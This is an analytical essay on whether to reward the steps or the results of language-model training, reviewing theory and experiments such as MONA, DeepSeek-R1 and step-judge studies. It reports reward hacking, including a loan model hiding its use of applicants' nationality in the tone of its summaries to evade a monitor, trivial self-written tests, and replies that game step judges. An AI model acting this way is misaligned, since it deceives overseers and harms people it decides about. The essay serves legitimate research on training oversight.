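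A trainer could always make the step scores add up to the total by including the whole history in the state and assigning the entire score to the last step. But attempts with different histories would then never share a state, so she would lose coverage. This happens in the usual set-up for language models, where the state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then becomes essentially as demanding as coverage of whole trajectories. To benefit from their theorem, the trainer needs a coarser description of the state, such as which files have changed and which tests pass. The description must leave out enough detail that different attempts reach the same state, but keep everything that affects what happens next.

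More data will not help when the truth is not among the candidates, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the missing knowledge matters only if a new policy uses A or B without the other.

### Learners that collect their own data

Jia and colleagues assume someone has already collected the data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that explore. They replace coverage with coverability, the best coverage that any fixed set of data could provide for all the policies under consideration. When coverability is small, their algorithm learns from results almost as efficiently as a comparable algorithm learns from step rewards, within roughly a factor of *H*.

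Fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail here, because a wrong reward function may lead the learner to places where it collects no information that would correct the error. In the worst case, the learner never recovers. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating rewards and values together, with a bonus for optimistic estimates.

The paper also constructs a two-step task where result labels are far worse than step labels, although the trainer knows how actions change the state. The rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed to learn the task grows roughly as *d*² with step rewards, but exponentially in *d* with results alone. So the near-equivalence depends on coverage, and even a short task can be hard to learn from results alone.

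### Steps far from the result

Emadi finds another exponential cost, this time in the distance between a step and the result. The learner in this model sees every state but has no labels for the steps. Suppose a good step and a bad one lead to different distributions over the next state, and let Δ² measure that difference. Each later step blurs it, so that at most a fraction η survives. To tell from results alone whether a step was good, with a total error probability of at most ε, the trainer needs at least

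(1 − ε)² / (η^*k* · Δ²)

attempts, where *k* is the number of steps between the action and the result. The middle column below uses this formula with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The last column follows from the same assumptions and gives the most that the step can change the chance of success:

| Steps before the result | Attempts needed | Largest effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
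| 50 | 1,600 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 100 | 305,000 | 0.08 points |
| 200 | 11 billion | 0.0004 points |

The last column makes the barrier less alarming. The trainer can't detect these early steps because they hardly affect the result. But Emadi holds later behaviour fixed, so this is true only if the learner keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose an early choice is essential, and the learner must then get 100 further steps right, managing each one 90% of the time. Even after the right choice, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so the choice seems not to matter, though it would matter a great deal for a more reliable learner.

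The formula also applies only to tests that compare final results. A trainer with the log can learn from results which late states are promising, then judge earlier steps by how often they lead to those states. Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to the coverage coefficient growing exponentially with length. That is plausible when the state is the full text. But if attempts keep mixing among a few broad states, as in some of Emadi's examples, every state stays well covered, and the record of intermediate states should help.

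Running many attempts from the same point has limited benefit. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, Emadi's analysis implies that any number of them is equivalent to at most 10 independent ones. Checking a few intermediate steps helps much more, because each check restarts the decay. In a 200-step task with the numbers above, a reliable check every 50 steps reduces the number of attempts needed in the hardest case from 11 billion to about 1,600. The trainer may therefore not have to judge every step. Completed subgoals would be natural places for these checks, and the best judge in the OSWorld-Pro tests recognised them almost as well as a person.

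### Evidence that step labels help

The best-known experiment in favour of step labels dates from 2023. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used models based on the original GPT-4 to solve competition mathematics problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was correct. Each reward model then picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts at a new problem.

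The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the model trained on results alone no matter how many solutions the two had to choose from. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on results and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of training on easier school problems.

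The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used their large reward model trained on step labels to label the data. The small models were trained on the same solutions, and only the kind of label differed. Those trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200.

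Part of the gap between result labels and step labels arose because a final-answer check wrongly passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the large model labelled whole solutions instead, result labels worked noticeably better, though still not as well as step labels.

The rest of the gap is less surprising because step labels give more information about wrong solutions. In a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. In a wrong one, the step labels also locate the first mistake, since the labelling stopped there. If that mistake is equally likely to be at any of 16 steps, its location adds four bits of information.

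None of this contradicts Jia and colleagues. They suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms, but their theorem compares the two kinds of label only up to polynomial factors in the length, and a factor of ten or a hundred matters to someone paying for data. Lightman and colleagues tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and did not use the reward models to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

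### A claimed size for the gap

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to give the exact size of the advantage. For solutions with *H* steps, result labels would require about *H*/ln *H* times as many examples as step labels, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim assumes "chain non-redundancy", the mild condition that two possible solvers can give the same answers equally often while reasoning differently.

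The proof does not support the ratio. With *T* examples and a constant *d* for the complexity of the problem, the thesis states that the error is at most *dH* ln(*T*/*H*)/*T* with step labels and at least *dH* ln *T*/*T* with result labels. Dividing the second by the first gives ln *T*/ln(*T*/*H*), which is about 1.3 for a million examples with 20 steps each. The longer proof in the appendix gives a different ratio, *T*/ln *T*, which depends on the number of examples instead of the number of steps. The sample sizes in that proof would even imply that learning from result labels takes fewer examples than learning from step labels when the target error is small.

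It is also unclear why the learner in the thesis would need to find the faulty step. The learner has to decide whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, and a result label records exactly that.

Guo's experiment is more useful than the theorem. On the same kind of competition problems, result labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels to reach a 15% error rate. The solutions averaged about 14 steps, and a measurement at one average length cannot confirm a formula for how the ratio grows with solution length. A ratio of that size is also compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem.

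### Judges that learn to find errors from results

Result labels can also train the model that judges the steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model read a solution, reason about it in writing, label every step, and then give an overall verdict. The reward depended only on the verdict, and was 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise.

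The judge became better at labelling steps anyway. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, the score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions with result labels. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training, and an older model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5.

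The written reasoning seems essential. A related model's score rose by 13.9 points when it could reason before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 when it could not. Getting better at mathematics does not fully explain the improvement. The same model scored 62.8 on ProcessBench after being trained to solve problems, and 77.7 after being trained to judge solutions.

Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality. Let *D* be the true verdict, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the judge's written reasoning, and *R* what the judge can tell before it starts reasoning. If *P* is its error rate on verdicts and *h*(*P*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with that probability, then

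information in *Z* about *Y*, given *R* ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*) − *h*(*P*) − *H*(*D*|*Y*,*R*).

The terms on the right are how uncertain the verdict is beforehand, how much uncertainty the judge's errors leave, and how uncertain the verdict would remain for someone who knew every step label. Suppose the two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels determine the verdict. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels. If the step labels would instead leave half a bit of uncertainty about the verdict, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

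This guarantee is limited because a judge could satisfy the inequality without knowing where the error is. When any bad step makes the solution wrong, the verdict alone provides information about the step labels, since it shows whether they contain an error. The evidence that judges learn to locate errors therefore comes from the experiments.

The experiments also show when the method fails. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved its verdicts, but its step labels got worse after an early peak, which suggests it had found a shortcut to the verdict. Gains were much smaller on the agent trajectories of AgentProcessBench, where the small Qwen model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it left something out or searched in the wrong place, without taking any clearly invalid step. The method works best on mathematics,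 where steps are easier to judge. It also seems to strengthen a model's existing ability to check steps, and works less well on models that lack this ability.

A trainer with a few step labels can combine them with result labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a model that estimates, at each step, the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning or repairs broken reasoning. From these estimates it computes the probability that the reasoning is sound after each step. Where step labels exist, they train this probability directly. Result labels train its value at the last step, which also adjusts the estimates for all the earlier steps. The model does not assume that step values add up, because one break can ruin the result and a later repair can save it.

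### A principal who sees only one result

Holmström's principal sees one running time from one machine, but she doesn't have to learn from it, because she already knows what effort to ask for. A principal without that knowledge has to learn from the result. If she sees only one attempt, in which the agent did A and B and succeeded, she cannot tell how much each action contributed.

In the two-task model, repetition quickly improves the principal's estimates of the tasks' returns, even though she gets no better at judging a task by looking at it. Suppose she starts with no knowledge, like the learner in the earlier case, and there is the same amount of luck in each result. After one scored attempt at each task, her estimates have a correlation of only 0.32 with the true returns. After three attempts at each, the correlation is 0.5, just above the 0.47 at which assigning the task became better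 than paying for output. After a hundred, it is 0.96.

Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 400 attempts with each of two actions. Someone who hires a builder once will never have that many. A large employer may see hundreds of similar jobs, but the workers differ, they learn from one job to the next, and they may change their behaviour if they know the employer is comparing them. A trainer, by contrast, can run the same version of a learner thousands of times from the same starting point.

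### What a step is worth if nobody can judge it

A record can be useful even when no judge can evaluate its steps. If nobody can tell from one log whether an action was good, a trainer may still be able to tell from ten thousand logs with reliable scores. The trainer only has to recognise from the logs when the action recurs.

But the trainer can estimate step values only if she can score results, and then she could simply reward the results. Estimating step values mainly speeds up learning, because the learner gets credit for the right action sooner. She has no scores to fit for the rewritten module whose benefits appear two years later, so the log remains as hard to judge as before.

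She might apply step values learned from tasks she can score to tasks she can't. Lightman and colleagues' results on new exams suggest that this can work when the new tasks differ modestly from the scored ones. But as the coverage term implies, the fitted values are mostly guesswork for actions or states that were rare in the scored tasks.

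## When rewarding the method is justified

The economic argument for paying an agent for his actions instead of his results has three premises:

1. The principal sees the action.
2. She knows which action is best.
3. Paying for results is costly.

If all three conditions hold, she should name the best action and pay for it. The principal in Holmström's model does this with a forcing contract, and the construction company in Prendergast's example does something similar in Canada.

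### Testing the premises in reinforcement learning

The first premise mostly holds in training, because the log contains nearly every outward action and the trainer can usually record more.

The second condition often fails as stated, because the principal may not know the best next step, but a weaker version would be enough. In the two-task model, a principal whose estimates had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the true returns did as well by assigning the task as by paying for output.

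But training also needs a judge that stays accurate on whatever the learner does after training. The economic argument takes the equivalent for granted, because an instruction stays as good as it was when a manager follows it. A learner tries many actions, and training reinforces whichever score highest, including those the judge overrates. Suppose a judge is accurate except on one odd kind of step, which it overrates by a full point. If one step in a thousand is of that kind, the mistake adds 0.001 to the average score. If training raises that share to half, the mistake adds 0.5. A test on ordinary logs cannot establish that the judge will stay accurate after such a change.

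The third premise needs a new justification. Paying for results is costly in Holmström's model because it exposes a risk-averse agent to luck, but a learner has no income to protect. Rewarding results has other drawbacks, though. Success may be too rare to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes training a reasoning model on 16 attempts at each question, scoring each attempt relative to the others. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases, and the model learns nothing from that question. Results can also be slow to arrive. The same team made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long. Finally, a learner may get a good result in a way the trainer would have rejected if she had understood it.

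A trainer should reward a step if her judgement of it will stay accurate after the learner has trained on it, and if her remaining mistakes will do less harm than relying on results would. That harm can be wasted attempts, delay or exploitation. This conclusion is narrower than the economists'.

### Four combinations of steps and results

Whether she can meet this standard depends on the task:

| | She can judge the result | She cannot judge the result |
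|---|---|---|
| She can judge the steps | Competition mathematics | Sealing nuclear waste |
| She cannot judge the steps | A machine-checked proof | Creative writing |

In competition mathematics, both the answer and the working can be rewarded, because the answers are known and a trained judge can find most of the errors in the working. The answer should define success because it is more reliable, but step scores can make learning faster. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that small models trained with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of a model trained on answers alone.

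In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis said that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

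Lean checks every step of a proof, but only for validity. A useless lemma passes as easily as a brilliant one, so the check doesn't show which ideas to pursue. Judges who score ideas by how promising they look might have discouraged this one, since many published results assumed the hypothesis was true. A trainer with such a checker should reward the finished proof and leave the choice of ideas to the learner. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much easier than judging the search for a proof.

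When results come late, people may only be able to reward the steps meant to produce them. Finland built the Onkalo repository to isolate spent nuclear fuel for around 100,000 years. Nobody can wait that long to see whether it works, but inspectors can check the welds on the copper canisters. Paying for sound welds makes sense because corrosion experiments and geology provide separate evidence that sound canisters help to contain the waste. The inspectors cannot tell from a weld whether copper was the right metal, and some researchers have disputed how fast copper corrodes in groundwater without oxygen.

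The rewritten software module is a similar case, since its benefits may take two years to appear. If past projects show that good tests reduce maintenance costs, a trainer can reward the learner for writing them, but that evidence doesn't justify rewarding every step that merely looks careful.

For creative writing, the trainer may have no reliable way to judge either the steps or the result. For such tasks, DeepSeek's researchers mainly had people produce examples for the model to imitate. They used reinforcement learning only briefly, adding rewards based on human preferences in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward.

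Imitation is a sensible approach when the trainer can judge neither steps nor results. She has to choose good examples, which is easier than scoring everything a learner might invent, but the learner is then less likely to surpass those examples. She can also try to change the task, for instance by separating out a part whose result she can check. If the stakes are high and none of this works, she should leave the decision to a person, since more training would only fit the learner more closely to a score she has no reason to trust.

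### Prohibitions and rankings

A trainer who cannot say which step is best may still know that some steps are unacceptable. Ranking a learner's 20 possible actions means getting 190 pairwise comparisons right, while deciding which to forbid takes only 20 yes-or-no answers, most of them obvious.

She also needs to know less about the circumstances to forbid an action such as deleting the only backup, because it is a bad idea under almost any circumstances. In the earlier notation, *V*(*a*,*s*) is low for every *s* she considers possible. By contrast, whether to rewrite a module or patch it depends on how the software will develop.

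A mistake usually does less harm too. If she wrongly forbids a good action, the learner loses that action but can still use results to choose among the rest, whereas a bad ranking can distort every choice. Prohibitions can therefore be useful on tasks where full method rewards would fail, as with the small penalties developers already attach to particular actions of coding agents.

A prohibition is much weaker when the learner can get the same effect in another way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a prohibition with simulated loan applications. A language model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model, the monitor, read each summary and deducted up to 1 point if it mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the correct label and lost 1 point otherwise.

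The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with their nationality every time. A model could therefore average a score of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality, but could score 1 by using it.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it gave a favourable account of her finances. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it called her margin extremely low and in need of careful consideration. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

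A heavier penalty would not have solved this. Using nationality could raise the score by up to 0.6, so the penalty would have had to be at least 300 times as heavy to cancel that gain. Even then, it would have punished whatever set off the monitor, and the change of tone did not set it off.

An accident in one run suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

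The prohibition failed because it covered mentioning nationality, which the monitor could recognise, while the trainer objected to using it. No single summary clearly showed that nationality had been used. The researchers saw this only when they compared applications that differed in nationality alone, and a trainer would have to suspect nationality before she thought of making that comparison. Prohibitions work best when the forbidden act is itself the harm, as with deleting a backup, and work badly when many different acts could cause the harm.

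### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues kept the monitor and removed the reward for getting round it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets what they call multi-step reward hacking, where the learner gets a high reward through an undesired plan that takes at least two steps.

In another of their experiments, a model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A judge rewarded the tests because they were correct. Their only fault was that they were too easy to pass.

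At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

*r*(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ) + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. Training then works as follows:

1. The learner makes complete attempts as usual.
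2. The trainer cuts each attempt into single steps.
3. Each step receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what the step actually led to.
4. The algorithm updates the policy as if each step were a whole attempt.

In the loan experiment, the summary was now rewarded only with the monitor's score, and the decision only with its own score. A slanted summary was therefore no longer rewarded for making the later decision more accurate. The model trained this way scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality had no effect on its score. The two kinds of training used the same rewards and the same monitor, and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also reinforced the summary.

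Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal diagram. An ordinary learner can gain by influencing any later state or reward, but a learner trained with MONA can gain only by influencing the current state, the immediate reward and the approval for the current step. It could still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer, so it is still under pressure to conform to the overseer's expectations. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge.

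### Why MONA discards information

Most arguments for step rewards are about the information they provide. MONA instead uses them to withhold from each step the information in later results, because that information reinforces long-range exploits.

This rules out methods that derive step values from results, however accurate those values are. Farquhar and colleagues tested an approval score of this kind on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score depended on whether that decision was correct. The learner again conveyed nationality through tone, because this improved the fixed copy's decisions. Approval must reflect whether the overseer thinks beforehand that the plan is good.

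The drawback is that the learner is unlikely to discover good plans the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty producing the move, because the overseer would have had to approve it before seeing how the game went.

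A learner trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the true value of taking the current step and then letting an expert take over, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step, the learner can choose a better action than the expert would, even though the approval is calculated as if the expert will act from then on.

The trainer can also compromise by counting rewards from the next few steps and using approval in place of later rewards. In a small grid world, counting rewards over more steps made exploitation more likely but also helped the learner complete the task when the approval was inaccurate.

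Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually notice exploits and correct the reward. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which give them more room for plans that nobody notices. MONA is most attractive when a hidden exploit could do serious damage and an unexpected success would be worth comparatively little. It would be a poor choice for a Go program, because winning is exactly what the trainer wants.

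### Later tests of MONA

The grid world experiment, Camera Dropbox, has been the easiest to repeat. An agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for pushing in each of them.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data and found that the agent trained in the ordinary way exploited the reward in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For the agent trained with MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. The approval in that experiment came from a computed solution to the task, which no trainer would have for a hard problem.

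Heath therefore replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from exploitation. The best agent trained this way never exploited the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It suggests that getting useful approval from a learned judge may be harder than getting safe behaviour from a perfect one.

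In an addition to the original work, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always exploited the reward, and the agent stopped doing so. They also report a less successful experiment in which two language models bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but neither produced stable collusion, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

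### The case against learned step rewards

Outside a grid world, a trainer would probably need a learned model to approve each step. DeepSeek's researchers tried learned step rewards while developing their reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
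- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

Their alternative, training with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, raised an early version's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. They still found step judges useful for choosing among finished solutions, and warned that their failure did not prove the approach could not work.

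The objection about defining a step applies mainly to continuous written reasoning, because an agent that uses tools has natural steps, such as a search or an edit. The labelling problem has also eased. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on result labels alone, and it learned to locate errors, though it did worse than o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The most serious objection to rewarding the method is still that models can exploit the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a step reward for matching the points in human critiques. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model produced far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its step reward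 rose while its result reward fell.

Cheng and colleagues found even odder behaviour in mathematics. One model wrote about how to approach problems without solving them, because the judge gave such steps high scores. Another put its whole solution into one very long step. Others answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed.

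### How later work made step rewards useful

Cheng and colleagues put much of the blame on the usual practice of adding up step rewards. Suppose a sound solution has four steps that score 0.5 each, while a padded one has nine such steps and an error that scores −1. The totals are 2 and 3.5, so padding earns the learner more reward. If a solution's value is instead the score of its worst step, the sound solution gets 0.5 and the padded one gets −1.

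Their method applies this idea to each step. If *w* is the worst of *n* steps, the return credited to step *t* is

min(*r*ₜ, …, *r*ₙ) if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*.

Steps leading up to the error share the penalty for it, while later steps are neither rewarded nor penalised. The implementation used a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the models' average scores had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. The new rule avoided this collapse. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for three small models, which are old by current standards:

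| Model | Before training | Step rewards only | Result rewards only | Step rewards, with results for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step rewards therefore did about as well as result rewards, and the mixture did best, with an average of 53.3. But its lead is less certain than it appears, because most of it comes from one of the five tests, AMC23. The model trained with the mixture scored 82.5% on that test, while the two models trained with a single kind of reward each scored 60%. On the other four tests, it averaged about 46, compared with about 45 for each of the others.

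The step-only scores also depend on knowing when to stop training, because Cheng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each model. Training on step rewards alone broke down again at training step 270, when the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step rewards rose. Only someone who knew the right answers could have seen this drop. Adding answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

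Checking solutions against known answers did not always prevent training from collapsing. In a run with step rewards at double weight, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

Other recent methods also tie step rewards to results. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of successful attempts from those of failures. The learner receives the classifier's output as a step reward, along with the result reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticises most existing judges for scoring each step in isolation. *VeriGate* (2026) treats step supervision as useful in principle and asks how to add it while keeping the reliability of checked answers. In *Learning Process Rewards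 via Reasoning State Propagation*, increasing the number of result labels per step label from one to nine raised the resulting learner's accuracy from about 63.2% to 65.8%.

These successes counter DeepSeek's claim that step rewards add too little to be worthwhile. They do less to answer the objection that models exploit step rewards, because the methods rely on results to limit that exploitation. The evidence is therefore strongest for tasks where a trainer can judge results. A trainer who cannot judge them has the greatest need for step rewards that work alone, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that step rewards eventually fail when used that way.

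### A worked choice: finishing a film trailer

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a small model to edit film trailers. In their Fine Cut task, the model receives a rough edit and a set of audio files, and must add sound and transitions without changing the pictures or their timing. A trainer has to decide whether to reward the finished trailer, the editing steps or both.

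She sees every action because the model works through recorded commands and tools, and she can judge some of the steps. Looking at the footage before choosing a transition is sensible, for example, but it is harder to say whether a twentieth look is useful. Relying on results is inefficient because, after result-only training, the model takes more than 60 turns per trailer and receives just one score, from an AI judge that reviews the finished edit.

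By the test set out earlier, step rewards are worth trying here, but only while the judge still has something useful to teach. Zhao and colleagues' training rule combines the two signals as

advantage of a step = *A*_result + λ · *A*_step.

*A*_result is how many standard deviations the trailer's score was above the average for attempts at the same task. *A*_step is the same measure for the judge's score of that step, compared with the same turn in other attempts. With λ = 0.5, training can reinforce a step in a trailer that scored one standard deviation below average, if the step itself scored more than two standard deviations above its own average.

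When all the trailers score the same, *A*_result is zero and only the step judge's scores affect the training. This helps early on, when the model can barely use its tools. Later it becomes a problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences between steps that all score well.

Zhao and colleagues compared three options over 50 updates:

| Reward | Fine Cut score |
|---|---|
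| No training | 0.152 |
| Result only | 0.201 |
| Result plus a constant step reward | 0.239 |
| Result plus a step reward that fades out | 0.293 |

With the constant step reward, the model first got better at using its tools and checking the footage. It then began reasoning for too long and repeating tool calls. Its step rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its result scores fell. In the most successful version, the step reward had its full weight for 20 updates, dropped gradually to zero over the next ten, and stayed there for the last 20.

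The trainer should therefore use both rewards at first and remove the step reward once step scores rise but the trailers don't improve. The evidence for this is limited, since the test had only 26 Fine Cut tasks from six films. Related Gemini models also scored both the steps and the results, so some of the gain may reflect biases the models share.

For the shorter editing tasks in the same study, she should start with result rewards alone. Step rewards did not improve shot selection or the rough cut, and they helped only slightly with ordering shots. If she had no way to score finished trailers, she could not tell when to remove the step reward on Fine Cut. She would then do better to keep that stage of training short and have a human editor watch a few trailers before continuing.
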